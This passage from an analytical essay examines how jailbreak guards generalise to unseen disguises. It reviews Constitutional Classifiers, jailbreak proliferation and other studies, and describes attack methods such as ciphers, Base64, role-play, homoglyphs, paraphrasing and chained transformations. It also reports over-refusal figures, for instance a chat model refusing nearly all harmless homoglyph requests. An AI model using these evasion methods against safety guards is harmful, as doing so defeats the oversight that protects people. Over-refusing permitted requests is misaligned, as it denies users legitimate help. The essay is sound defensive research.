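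Training a guard on many disguises may not be enough if most of the disguised requests are about a few subjects. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studied transformations that affect every class of image in the same way, such as changes in lighting. Networks learned to ignore them for classes with many training examples but did much worse for classes with few. By analogy, a guard that has seen a thousand enciphered questions about bread and five about brewing might handle the cipher well only when the subject is bread.

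Model capacity is the weakest premise on its own. Sharma and colleagues trained guards of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more attacks. For input classifiers, the gap in detection between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also shrank with size. But larger language models generally also have better language comprehension from pretraining, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of pretraining. Greater capacity also makes it easier to memorize a list of disguises. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks with enough capacity to master eight distortions, but the networks still failed on the ninth.

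A network can even be reliable on transformed images without treating them as versions of the originals. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* that one part of the network might specialize in clean images and another in blurred ones. To check for this, they transformed only some categories of object during training, then tested the network on transformed objects from the other categories. The equivalent for the baking guard would be to encipher only questions about bread in training, then test it on enciphered questions about cake.

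### Six predictions

The hypotheses make different predictions about disguised text, both harmful and harmless. In this table, a known disguise appeared in training, and a new disguise belongs to a style that did not. Recombinations of known disguises fall between the two.

| Text | Concept of harm | List of disguises | Suspicion of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | Flags | Flags | Flags |
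| Harmless, plain | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Harmful, known disguise | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Harmless, known disguise | Passes | Passes if training included harmless examples in it | Flags, unless training included harmless examples in it |
| Harmful, new disguise | Flags | Misses | Flags |
| Harmless, new disguise | Passes | Passes | Flags |

If a guard catches most harmful text in a new disguise, that is evidence against it having learned only a list of disguises. But a guard that learned a concept of harm and a guard that flags anything disguised would both catch this text. Only harmless text in the same disguise can distinguish them, because the first guard should pass it and the second should flag it. Both tests are necessary, because a guard that passes the harmless text might pass everything in that disguise.

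Even the rows on which the hypotheses agree are worth testing. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) found that some specialized guards then on the market recognized known jailbreak patterns but caught almost none of the harmful questions asked directly. A guard that catches harmful requests only in familiar disguises must be reacting largely to the disguise.

Harmless text in a known disguise is a weaker test, because developers can train on it directly. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector trained on plain text flagged 78% of harmless but risky-sounding prompts placed in a jailbreak template. Adding such prompts to the training data as harmless examples cut the figure to 0%, and the detector still caught every harmful prompt in the template. This solved the problem for that template, but it is unclear whether the detector stopped reacting to templates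 in general or learned an exception for this one. The original 78% also shows that a detector can react to a template without having trained on disguised attacks, which is another reason to test a control guard.

Some datasets cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a collection of texts used to test prompt-injection detectors. In two thirds of the collection, every malicious text was inside one of four wrappers and every harmless text was inside a fifth wrapper. As with the one-sided datasets in Fomin's benchmark, a high score on these texts would not show that a detector had used anything beyond the opening words.

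The deciding cell has a clear demonstration in chat models, although these refuse requests themselves and are not guards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, both in plain text and in homoglyphs. Two of the models show the problem best:

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, homoglyphs | Harmless, homoglyphs |
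|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% refused | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% refused | 11% | 91% | 30% |

When requests were written in homoglyphs, Llama stopped distinguishing harmful ones from harmless ones, while Qwen still did so fairly well. Results on harmful requests alone hide this and make Llama look slightly safer than Qwen. Much of Llama's reaction was to the accompanying instructions, which described the text as encoded and asked the model to work with the encoding. When those instructions accompanied harmless plain text, Llama refused 83% of requests and Qwen refused 12%. Llama's reaction also varied by encoding. With mathematical bold characters, it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

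Neither guard in *Unread or Unenforced?* blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any genuine cipher, whereas a guard that treated every disguise as suspicious would have blocked most of them. For these ciphers, the remaining explanations are that the guards had learned a list of disguises that didn't include them, or that the guards couldn't read them. Zhang and colleagues also looked for prompts that a guard had blocked even though the probe found no harmful content in the guard's activations. In the six combinations of guard and encoding that they could measure best, there was at most one such prompt in 100. They caution that this count may be too low because the probe had been trained on the plain versions of the same prompts.

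One disguise even made WildGuard less likely to flag a prompt. It blocked 45 of 100 harmless prompts in plain text but only 25 of 100 harmful ones whose letters carried extra accent-like marks. The experiment did not control which encodings were in the guards' training data, so it does not show what they learned from augmentation. But it is evidence against the idea that these two guards flag text just because it looks odd.

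The form of an input can also lead prompt-injection detectors to score attacks too low. Biswas hid harmless-sounding instructions in ordinary documents, which makes them attacks whatever they ask for. The average score from the detector ProtectAI v2 fell from 0.523 when the instructions stood alone to 0.070 when they were inside a document. Meaningless padding of the same length, which is not a plausible disguise, raised the score.

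### A poem, a novelist and an innocent question

Suppose someone enciphers a poem about autumn and asks a model to decode it. If the policy allows ciphers, a guard that has a concept of harm and can read the cipher should pass the poem, while a guard that suspects any disguise should flag it. But the instructions for Anthropic's input classifier ban lessons in ciphers and require it to flag any conversation that is too obfuscated to understand. Under such a policy, even a guard that applies the rules perfectly will flag many enciphered poems, so a test that distinguishes the two kinds of guard would need a disguise that the policy does not ban.

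Role-play is such a disguise. The same instructions warn that a harmful request may hide in fiction, but they also say that a conversation about a cake recipe is harmless if nothing about it is strange. A guard should therefore judge role-play by its content, but it can flag a cipher for its form alone. The same guard can be right to follow the harm hypothesis for role-play and the suspicion hypothesis for ciphers.

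This makes the novelist a better test than the poet. Suppose a novelist asks the model protected by the baking guard for a scene in which an old baker scolds an apprentice for burning the bread. The request has the same characters and setting as a role-play that asks for the recipe, but it doesn't ask for help with baking. To pass the scene and flag the recipe, the guard has to rely on more than the fictional frame. *Hiding in Plain Text* uses a dataset with harmless prompts of this kind. In one of them, a character in a film script explains, in precise steps, how to protect creative work from piracy. Jailbreaks often demand precise detail inside a fiction, but the goal of this prompt is innocent.

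*SelfGuard* (2026), which introduces a detector for attacks that combine text and images, tested four detectors on 218 harmless role-plays and found false-positive rates from 6.9% for SelfGuard to 34.0% for JailDAM. SelfGuard did worse on harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words, flagging 18.4% of them. Sangfor's retraining showed how much harmless examples can help with a known style, but a test of the suspicion hypothesis would have to put the novelist's scene in a frame missing from the retraining data, perhaps an exchange of letters or a radio play.

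The last case starts with a forbidden question and paraphrases it until it is innocent:

1. How do I bake bread?
2. How do I turn dough into a loaf?
3. What does heat do to dough?
4. What does heat do to the proteins in wheat?

The second question still asks for help with baking, the fourth is about food chemistry, and people could reasonably disagree about the third. A guard with a concept of harm should stop flagging the questions at some point in the sequence. The other two guards might also stop, since the fourth question does not look like a disguise, known or unknown. The case therefore can't distinguish between the hypotheses, but it does test the labels, because augmentation would still mark the fourth question as harmful.

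Sharma and colleagues name this kind of rewriting as one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports from people attacking Anthropic's prototype. The other was drawing out very long answers that collected points from the automatic grader. In one example of rewriting, an attacker replaced the name of a toxin with the word "protein". The guarded model may still interpret the question as the attacker intended and give a harmful answer, which a guard that checks answers should block. If the answer is harmless too, letting the question through was correct. An evaluation that keeps the original label would count that correct verdict as a miss, and training on the example with that label would teach the guard to block questions about food chemistry.

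## The Constitutional Classifiers test on withheld transformations

Sharma and colleagues kept some disguises out of their training augmentation to test their chemical-weapons guards on them. In their main result, the guarded system blocked about 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without the guards. But the 95% figure comes from a larger set of attacks that also included familiar disguises, and it measures the input classifier, the output classifier and the guarded model together, so it does not directly measure how well a guard copes with a disguise it has never seen.

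### How the team built the attacks

The team started with ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised each one in many ways. They followed *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), a small programming language for writing jailbreaks. Its building blocks, called primitives, each make one change to a text, such as translating it, converting it to Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) or putting a fixed template around it. A primitive takes in text and returns text, so an attacker can chain several together:

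attack = T₃(T₂(T₁(x))).

For the baking guard, T₁ might encipher the word "bread", T₂ might put the question into a role-play, and T₃ might translate the role-play into French. Twenty primitives give 8,420 chains of up to three steps, counting different orders separately and allowing repeats, so thousands of attacks can come from a few independent ideas.

Sharma and colleagues took their primitives from published jailbreaks, weaknesses that internal red teamers had found in prototypes, and transformations such as ciphers, translation and rewriting by a language model. They kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Because some transformations overlapped with those used in training, they also built a held-out subset of 5,681 attempts whose primitives and transformations were absent from the augmentation pipeline. It includes some entirely new jailbreaks and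 some that the team designed specifically to get past classifiers.

Because of that filter, the test includes only attacks that a language model could understand, which are the ones a guard built from a language model is most likely to catch.

Before grading an answer, the team had a model turn any enciphered or translated text back into plain English. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least two relevant topics and at least a quarter of the number a helpful-only model covered on average, and a final model agreed that it addressed the question. This low bar counts some thin answers as successes, so if anything it makes the guards look worse.

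### Which attacks the figures rest on

Anthropic says in its blog post that the 14% and 95% figures come from 10,000 generated prompts. The other figures rest on different material:

| Result | What the team tested |
|---|---|
| 14% of attacks blocked without guards, about 95% with them | 10,000 attack prompts, with familiar and unfamiliar disguises |
| Output stopped too late in 1.17% of attempts | 10,000 full answers to these attacks |
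| Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 ordinary conversations with Claude |
| Refusals up by 3.4 percentage points | 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat |
| Smaller gap for larger input classifiers | All attacks, compared with the held-out attacks |

Sharma and colleagues call the attacks behind the 95% figure "held-out", but they say only that these include previously unseen strategies, so the figure doesn't describe the 5,681 attempts alone. An attack success rate of 4.4% on 10,000 prompts means about 440 successes. If the prompts contain all 5,681 attempts and every success came from that held-out subset, the success rate there would be 7.7%, so the system would have stopped at least 92% of those attempts. The subset could also have had no successes, in which case about 10% of the other attacks got through.

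Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) gives 95% as the share of attacks the guards stopped among those that got past Claude's own safety training. Those attacks made up 86% of the total, and 4.4% of the total also got past the guards, so the exact share is 94.9%. Counting every failed attack, including those stopped by safety training, gives 95.6%.

Most of the tests judged complete answers, so Sharma and colleagues also cut each answer off where the output classifier would have stopped it and checked whether the part a user would have seen was already harmful. It was in 117 of 10,000 cases, or about 1.2%. That rate is small compared with the 86% of attacks that succeeded without guards, but it is more than a quarter as large as the 4.4% success rate with them.

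On ordinary traffic, the guards raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic reports that the difference was not statistically significant. On chemistry conversations, the guards blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude already refused.

The team also found that no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. They take this as a sign that the guards protect against universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't rule out much. Suppose the 10,000 prompts consisted of 1,000 disguises, each applied to all ten questions. The 440 successes could still have come from 49 disguises, nearly all of which worked on nine of the ten questions, rather than from 44 that worked on every one. An attacker can also use a different disguise for the tenth question.

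### Classifier size, training data and number of transformations

In three further experiments, the team scaled up one factor at a time and measured how the detection rate changed at fixed limits on false positives. These experiments are more informative about unseen disguises than the 95% figure because the team tested the input and output classifiers separately and plotted results for the held-out attacks apart from those for the full set.

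The first experiment compared guards of five sizes. Larger input classifiers had a smaller gap between the full set and the held-out attacks. All five guards started from models in the Claude 3 Sonnet series and had the same training data and settings, but they varied widely in size. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used the same five models in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) and estimated that the smallest costs about 0.6% as much to run as the largest.

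They also mention that each smaller model trained on data in proportion to its size, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of capacity from that of pretraining.

One of their own experiments helps to separate them. They retrained only the last layer of the largest model as a guard against questions about biological weapons, using an early version of the training data from *Constitutional Classifiers*. The test mixed familiar transformations, withheld ones and prompts from human red teamers. The guard did about as well as a fully trained model that costs a quarter as much to run as the largest. Yet on data like its training data, its loss was much higher than that of fully trained models with the same test performance, and closer to that of much smaller models that did far worse on the test. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

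If a guard had only memorized a list of disguises, its test performance should depend on how well it fits its training data. This guard fit its training data poorly and still did well on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger base model made it generalize better, which would mean that much of its ability to recognize disguised attacks existed before any guard training. The evidence would be stronger if they had reported results for the withheld transformations separately.

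When Sharma and colleagues held robustness fixed at only 20%, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions from MMLU and GPQA, so they were not simply flagging more of everything. But the questions were in plain text, so the result shows that larger classifiers are better at assessing chemistry questions, not necessarily at seeing through disguises.

The second experiment varied the amount of training data for guards based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 1/64 of the tokens to all of them. More data made the guards substantially more robust.

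In the third experiment, the team trained input classifiers on 1, 4, 12, 30 or 66 kinds of transformation and output classifiers on 0, 1, 3 or 11. Training on more kinds generally improved detection. The experiment used a quarter of the training tokens, and because that total was fixed, adding kinds left fewer examples of each. At this scale, variety apparently helped more than repetition. The benefit could be larger or smaller with the full training set.

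A longer list of disguises could explain part of the improvement on the full set of attacks. Even a rising curve on the held-out attacks would fit a list whose entries each cover their near neighbors. Suppose that every transformation in training lets the guard catch a random 3% of unseen disguises, because they happen to resemble it. A guard trained on n transformations would then catch a share of

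1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which gives the following results:

| Transformations in training | Unseen disguises caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 12 | 31% |
| 30 | 60% |
| 66 | 87% |

This imaginary guard has no general rule for recognizing harm, yet it catches most unseen disguises by the end. Distinguishing it from a guard with such a rule would require measuring how closely each withheld disguise resembles the training disguises, as Mintun and colleagues did for images.

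### Why output classifiers did better on the withheld attacks

The output classifiers detected a higher percentage of the held-out attacks than of the full set. Sharma and colleagues call this counterintuitive and offer two explanations.

One explanation is that the attacks were new only to the input classifiers. The team had withheld transformations of the prompt, which an output classifier never receives. If someone asks for a bread recipe in an unfamiliar cipher and the model replies in plain English, the output classifier receives an ordinary bread recipe. So there was no particular reason for it to do worse. This explains why detection didn't drop, but not why it rose.

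The other explanation could account for the rise. In preliminary experiments, the held-out set contained more jailbreaks that impaired the guarded model's answers. The team suspects that these poorer answers are easier to catch because they look more suspicious.

Cunningham and colleagues later found that two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This makes the first half of the explanation plausible, although the attacks and the model were different and the experiment did not test whether the worse answers were easier to detect. One could check the second half by comparing only answers of equal quality, or only attacks that leave the answer in plain English. If the explanation is right, the output classifier's advantage on the held-out set should mostly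 disappear in these comparisons.

If poor answers do help the output classifier catch attacks, it is partly detecting strangeness, as the suspicion hypothesis predicts. It would then protect less well against a disguise that left the answers intact. Cunningham and colleagues think attackers can probably find such disguises, because the attacks they tried varied so much in how far they degraded the answers.

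The 95% is the combined result of both classifiers, so it doesn't show how well each one caught the withheld disguises. If the two made equally many mistakes, independently of each other, each could miss 23% of the attacks and the pair would still miss only about 5%. In a more extreme case, the input classifier could miss every withheld disguise while the output classifier caught nearly all the answers. The scaling experiments make that extreme case unlikely, and on a sample of prompts from human attackers, adding the prototype's input classifier alone cut the success rate from about 14% to 2%.

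### Ten questions and a test that guided development

The 5,681 held-out attempts are disguises of only ten questions, roughly 570 for each. The training data came from a constitution that covers the same subjects, so it probably included close relatives of all ten. A guard that has learned what forbidden chemistry questions look like needs only a few recognizable fragments to identify one in disguise. The test doesn't show how well such a guard would do on a less familiar subject.

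Using so few questions also makes the results less certain than the number of prompts suggests. Sharma and colleagues calculated their error bars as if every attempt were independent. If attempts on the same question tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of attempts is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total, m is the number per question and ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same question. A correlation of just 0.05 would make 10,000 attempts worth about 196 independent ones. The 95% interval around a 4.4% success rate would widen from 4.0–4.8% to 2.3–8.3%. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably not zero, since human attackers of the prototype found some questions much easier than others.

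The team set only two thresholds using the jailbreak dataset. A more serious concern is that they recommend this kind of evaluation set for "hill climbing", which means repeatedly using it to decide whether a change is an improvement. Even if no withheld attack enters the training data, developers who keep the changes that score well will gradually fit the guard to those attacks.

Picking the best of 20 equally good guards on 10,000 independent attempts would, by luck alone, lower the apparent success rate by less than half a percentage point. The larger risk is that the team chose augmentations or harmless categories that happen to suit these particular attacks. Some of the test's primitives came from weaknesses in earlier prototypes, and the developers had also been trying to fix those weaknesses.

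Outsiders can't judge how new the withheld transformations were, because Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for security reasons. An attack in the subset might use a new cipher similar to a known one, put an unfamiliar primitive inside a familiar role-play, or work unlike anything in training. A guard that had learned a list of disguises would catch the first two kinds much more easily than the third. A separate result for the "entirely novel" jailbreaks would be more informative than the average for the whole subset.

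Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor system by withholding human red teamers from training instead of transformations. On about 7,000 exchanges from these red teamers, their best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. This is a good test of new attackers but not necessarily of new attack styles, because two people can easily use the same role-play. When the team combined two classifiers, they again chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set.

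### Harmless text in the withheld disguises

The results count against the simplest form of the list hypothesis, that a guard misses every disguise absent from its training. As the input classifiers grew larger, they kept much of their ability on withheld attacks, and the experiment with a single retrained layer suggests why. The guard may still rely on a list that also covers disguises similar to those in training, and we can't rule this out while the withheld transformations are secret.

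It is harder to rule out that the classifiers reacted to the disguise itself, because every held-out prompt was harmful and the team tested for false positives with ordinary conversations and plain chemistry questions. OR-Bench, one of the sets the team used to tune the thresholds, consists of harmless prompts that sound risky. Zhang and colleagues searched its text and found no mention of encodings, ciphers or obfuscation. They point out that false positives on plain prompts don't show how often the classifiers would block harmless prompts in disguise. They also read eleven papers on attacks that transform text, and they argue that harmless content in attack form goes unstudied because research on attacks uses harmful text and research on excessive refusals doesn't transform its text.

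Low refusal rates on real traffic do not show whether the guards flag harmless text because of its unusual form, since few users disguise their text. If one conversation in a thousand contained such text and the guards flagged every one, refusals would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, well within the 0.38-point rise that the team measured.

The developers wanted the guard to treat ciphers as suspicious, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues confirm that the early training data already labelled prompts teaching a new cipher as forbidden. A guard that catches a withheld cipher may therefore have read the question, or it may only have recognized that someone was teaching a cipher. Recognizing an unfamiliar cipher is still generalization, but it requires no understanding of chemical weapons. An average over ciphers, role-plays and paraphrases mixes such catches with cases where the guard must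 judge the content.

At least for the prototype, the team augmented harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which should have discouraged the classifier from treating all disguised text as suspicious. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an input guard that the company Astroware AI modelled on *Constitutional Classifiers*, warns that a guard can learn to associate a language or script with harm if its training data use translation only as an attack. Astroware therefore used each of 46 languages for both harmful and harmless prompts. It also released the model's weights, so outsiders could disguise harmless questions in their own ways and count how many the guard flags.

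## Variants and recombinations of known styles

Anthropic kept its withheld transformations secret, but several other teams describe both the disguises they trained on and the ones they tested. Most of their tests use new variants or new combinations of known styles. If attackers mostly adapt what already works, these disguises will be more common than entirely new ones.

### One example and a thousand imitations

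In 2024, Peng and colleagues asked how much a defense can learn from a single observed attack. They used a kind of augmentation that they call jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads one successful jailbreak, summarizes its strategy and writes imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The team made about 1,000 imitations for each of six strategies and tried five defenses:

- regular expressions, which are text patterns that a language model wrote to match the attacks and imitations
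- a simple classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a small, fixed model represents a text
- Llama Guard 2, fine-tuned on the attacks, the imitations and ordinary harmless prompts
- Llama Guard 2 without fine-tuning, but with the five most similar known attacks in its instructions
- a reminder of the guarded model's principles, appended to the user's prompt

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After one observed example of each strategy, average attack success across three guarded models fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered variants. The familiar attacks kept about 0.4% of their original success rate, and the variants about 6.4%.

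A few more successful attacks would have halved the larger factor. The team ran each strategy on 100 requests per guarded model, about 1,700 attempts in all, so a 240-fold reduction leaves at most seven successes.

Adding imitations to the training set reduced the average share of attacks that got past the system with the fine-tuned guard from 12% with none to about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size by repeating examples, so the gain did not come from longer training. More imitations only halved the attack success rate for regular expressions and embeddings. A better imitator also helped the fine-tuned guard, but less. Attack success was about 40% lower with the strongest imitator they tried than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily as the imitators improved.

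Each imitation had to keep the original's strategy and change the request. Training on a thousand of them therefore exposes the guard to many requests in much the same disguise, which should help most with new requests in that disguise. The 12% and 1.3% figures cover familiar attacks and variants together, so they don't measure how much the imitations helped with variants alone. But if both test sets started from the same success rate, the two reductions imply that about 94% of the attacks that still succeeded were variants.

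### From number codes to Morse code

The cipher strategy is the clearest example of a variant. The guard trained on Caesar shifts and ASCII codes, which write each character as a number, and the test used Morse code. For the baking guard, the key words would look like this:

| Encoding | "bake bread" | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar shift of three | `ednh euhdg` | Training |
| ASCII codes | `98 97 107 101 32 98 114 101 97 100` | Training |
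| Morse code | `-... .- -.- . / -... .-. . .- -..` | Test |

A regular expression that matches long runs of numbers catches the second row but not the third. A classifier on embeddings is more flexible, but it can only use features that the fixed embedding model already computes. If that model places Morse code far from number codes, training on number codes does little to help the classifier detect Morse code. Fine-tuning can change the guard's internal features as well as its final rule, and Llama Guard 2 started as a language model whose pretraining probably included explanations of Morse code.

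Peng and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but one of their comparisons supports this account. The guard with five attacks in its instructions retrieved those attacks using the same embedding model as the simple classifier, but it left the verdict to Llama Guard 2. It lost less of its effectiveness on variants than the simple classifier did. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guards, draws the same general contrast between hand-written rules and learned classifiers.

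Catching Morse code after training on Caesar shifts is still compatible with all three hypotheses, if an entry on the list can cover ciphers in general. The harmless training examples were ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so nothing in the training data discouraged the guard from treating encoded text as suspicious. The team set the guard's threshold so that it would refuse no more than before, but measured refusals on the same kind of conversation.

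Some of the imitations may even have trained the guard to flag innocent requests written in the format of an attack. In one, the ASCII codes spelled out a muddled question about keeping network access secure. Another used the wording of a known jailbreak to ask for a device that would warn a community of an emergency. Peng and colleagues present these as failures of the imitating model but describe no step that removes them, so the guard presumably trained on them as harmful examples.

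The 15-fold reduction is also an average over very different changes. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and the variant only adds more examples. For another strategy, the team's variant added translated words, misspellings and random characters, all of which the guard could have seen in the training attacks of a third strategy. That is closer to a recombination than to a new variant. The average is therefore weak evidence about Morse code in particular.

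### How quickly jailbreaks changed in 2023

The value of catching variants depends on how much real attacks differ from earlier ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the detector that stayed fixed. Retraining on human labels did no better. This method only works if the detector already recognizes most of each week's new attacks, so the jailbreaks in this collection must have changed gradually. The researchers expect it to fail when a completely new technique appears.

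The data probably understate the problem for guards today. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were made by inserting different harmful requests into 76 templates from a popular website. The attackers also weren't adapting to this detector, and the collection excludes multi-turn jailbreaks.

A guard may need very little training to recognize a template. For *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. For each of ten attack types, they started from the same guard, updated it one prompt at a time, and tested it on 50 other prompts of that type. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates. Base64 and translation into Zulu took longest.

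With so small a model and only two examples to learn from, the guard more likely learned to recognize the disguises than to understand the requests inside them. Its performance on plain prompts barely changed, but Yang and colleagues did not test harmless prompts in the same ten disguises, so the guard could have learned to flag anything disguised. They also tested each update only on the type of attack it was meant to fix, so we don't know whether learning one type helped with another.

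### Three disguises that reached a deployed guard

Sangfor's self-updating guard provides that missing comparison. Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guard on every disguise in their study, including disguises that version had not yet been trained on. Between April and June 2026, the guard encountered three new disguises: requests rewritten in classical Chinese, role-play, and requests written as systems of equations.

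The updating system uses a language model to derive rewriting rules from the observed attacks, then applies several of them in a row to a plain request. The rules for classical Chinese change the vocabulary and grammar, replace explicit words with allusions, add a literary frame, or add ornaments such as honorifics. The training data therefore already contain many combinations within one style. Each new version starts from the same base model and trains on the data kept from every earlier update.

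Ming and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. They also tested the guard on attacks reproduced from published research on each disguise. Those sets contain only harmful prompts, so there can be no false alarms, and the detection rate r follows from

F1 = 2r / (1 + r).

The last two columns of this table use that conversion:

| Disguise added | F1 on Sangfor's test, before | After | F1 if a guard flagged everything | Published attacks caught, before | After |
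|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 69.8 | 59.8% | 88.6% |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 79.7 | 79.6% | 96.0% |
| Equations | 68.7 | 97.0 | 62.4 | 63.0% | 85.8% |

The middle column, calculated from the sizes of the test sets, shows how weak the earlier versions were. On classical Chinese and equations, they scored only a little better than a guard that blocked every prompt.

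Every update fixed the guard's weakness to the disguise it was built for, and the guard also caught more attacks that used other people's versions of that disguise. Its misses on the published role-play attacks fell by about four fifths. The published sets contain no harmless prompts, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with those gains, but the high F1 scores on Sangfor's own tests imply few false alarms there.

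Training on one disguise helped much less with other disguises. Training on classical Chinese raised F1 on role-play from 84.1 to 86.8, but F1 on equations barely changed, from 58.0 to 57.4. Three updates then taught the guard about new harmful subjects in undisguised language: false claims about territory, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling. During these updates, F1 on equations rose to 66.6. The role-play update that followed added only 2.1 points.

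The guard improved more on an unseen disguise during training on subjects than during training on other disguises. One possible reason is that Sangfor paired the harmful examples on each subject with harmless ones on the same subject, which would force the guard to focus on the request in each prompt. But the scores also changed without an obvious cause. Detection of the published equation attacks rose from 55.6% to 64.2% after the classical Chinese update, then fell to 54.8% after the next one. With only one training run per version, small gains are not evidence that training carries over to unseen disguises.

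Another comparison suggests that mastering known disguises may not prepare a guard for new ones. After the role-play update, Sangfor gave the guard an extra stage of reinforcement learning on all the data it had collected. This raised F1 on all five of the threats in its training data, and on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4. On equations, which the guard had not yet trained on, F1 fell from 73.2 to 68.7. By contrast, Anthropic's guard with a single retrained layer fit its training data poorly but still did well on attacks.

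### A dictionary of old tactics

The weak carry-over between Sangfor's disguises may matter less if attackers rarely invent new tactics. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that most new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of old ones. For example, two attack methods that look different both present a harmful request as academic work.

One study drew on 32 papers on jailbreaks, published between November 2022 and November 2024. It extracted 16,901 descriptions of tactics, many of them near-duplicates, by comparing plain harmful requests with their disguised versions. It then used attacks from before August 15, 2024 to build a dictionary of about 397 basic tactics, each with a name, a definition and an example.

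Dictionary learning, the general technique behind this, represents each item as a list of numbers z and looks for a small stock of building blocks D such that

z ≈ D a,

where most entries of a are zero. The nonzero entries say which building blocks the item uses and how much of each. If a few old tactics are enough to reproduce z for an attack from after the cutoff, the attack counts as a recombination. Dabas and colleagues needed only about five to seven on average. As they added more attacks to the dictionary, its ability to explain later ones rose and then leveled off, which they read as a sign that novelty is running out.

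The next step was to train models on combinations of tactics. Dabas and colleagues used a language model to rewrite plain harmful requests with several tactics at once, such as asking for executable code while claiming authority. They then trained two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, to resist the rewritten requests. Both gave fewer harmful answers to later attacks without refusing many more harmless requests. Covering more tactics in training helped, and models needed training on deeper combinations to withstand attacks that stacked several tactics.

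The cutoff makes this a better test than a random split, but the later attacks span only about three months. Researchers who published in the autumn of 2024 had read the earlier papers and often built on them. The result shows that published attacks resembled their recent predecessors, as Piet and colleagues found for jailbreaks circulating in 2023. It is weaker evidence about attackers who know which tactics a defense has covered and look for others.

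### From the model to a separate guard

Dabas and colleagues trained the target model itself, not a separate guard, so their result may not transfer to guards. A chat model that cannot decode a disguised request usually cannot answer it either, so the failure does little harm. But a small guard can fail to decode a prompt that the larger model it protects can decode and answer.

A developer can train a guard hard on disguises without affecting how well the guarded model writes or reasons. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3Guard, an openly available guard with 8 billion parameters. An automated attacker combined up to three strategies on each request, and the guard trained on the results. Over 20 rounds, the attacker's pool of strategies grew from 50 to 200. Training used only 25 disguised harmful prompts per round (500 in all) and nine times as many disguised harmless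 ones.

To test for something newer than a recombination, Qi and colleagues reserved whole families of attack that differed in how they worked and not only in wording. They took 30 strategies from these families and applied them to 100 harmful requests that were also absent from training. The prompts stayed the same for every guard:

| How the guard trained | Harmful prompts missed in reserved families |
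|---|---|
| First stage, with 50 strategies | 54% |
| Further rounds with the same 50 | 49% |
| Up to 200 strategies, chosen without regard to the guard's mistakes | 38% |
| Up to 200 strategies, chosen in light of its mistakes | 26% |

More training on the same strategies barely helped the guard, but training on a wider variety of strategies helped considerably, as did targeting the guard's current weaknesses. The benefit of variety agrees with Sharma and colleagues' finding that guards improve as the number of transformations grows. But the attacker combined strategies in every row of the comparison, so the results show the benefit of training on more strategies without isolating the benefit of training on combinations.

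Training on disguised harmless prompts made the guard block far fewer harmless requests. The finished guard let through 98.8% of a set of everyday questions about the physical world and 80.0% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Those shares fell to 81.5% and 59.0% when the harmless training prompts were left undisguised, and to 58.2% and 25.0% when there were none. Detection of harmful prompts rose in both cases, but Qi and colleagues suspect this was because the guards were simply more cautious.

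*WildGuard* (2024) already mixed disguised harmless prompts with disguised harmful ones in the training set for the guard of that name. However, the everyday questions and sensitive requests in Qi and colleagues' tests were in plain language, so their results don't show how often the guard they tested would block harmless prompts in the reserved families. Some of the fall from 54% to 26% could reflect a greater tendency to block any strange-looking text.

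### Does a familiar description make an attack detectable?

The argument that guards will catch new attacks assumes that new attacks consist of old tactics, that a developer can train a guard on all the old tactics, and that the guard will recognize each tactic in any form and in any combination with others. The dictionary supports the first assumption, but describing attacks in terms of old tactics does not guarantee the third.

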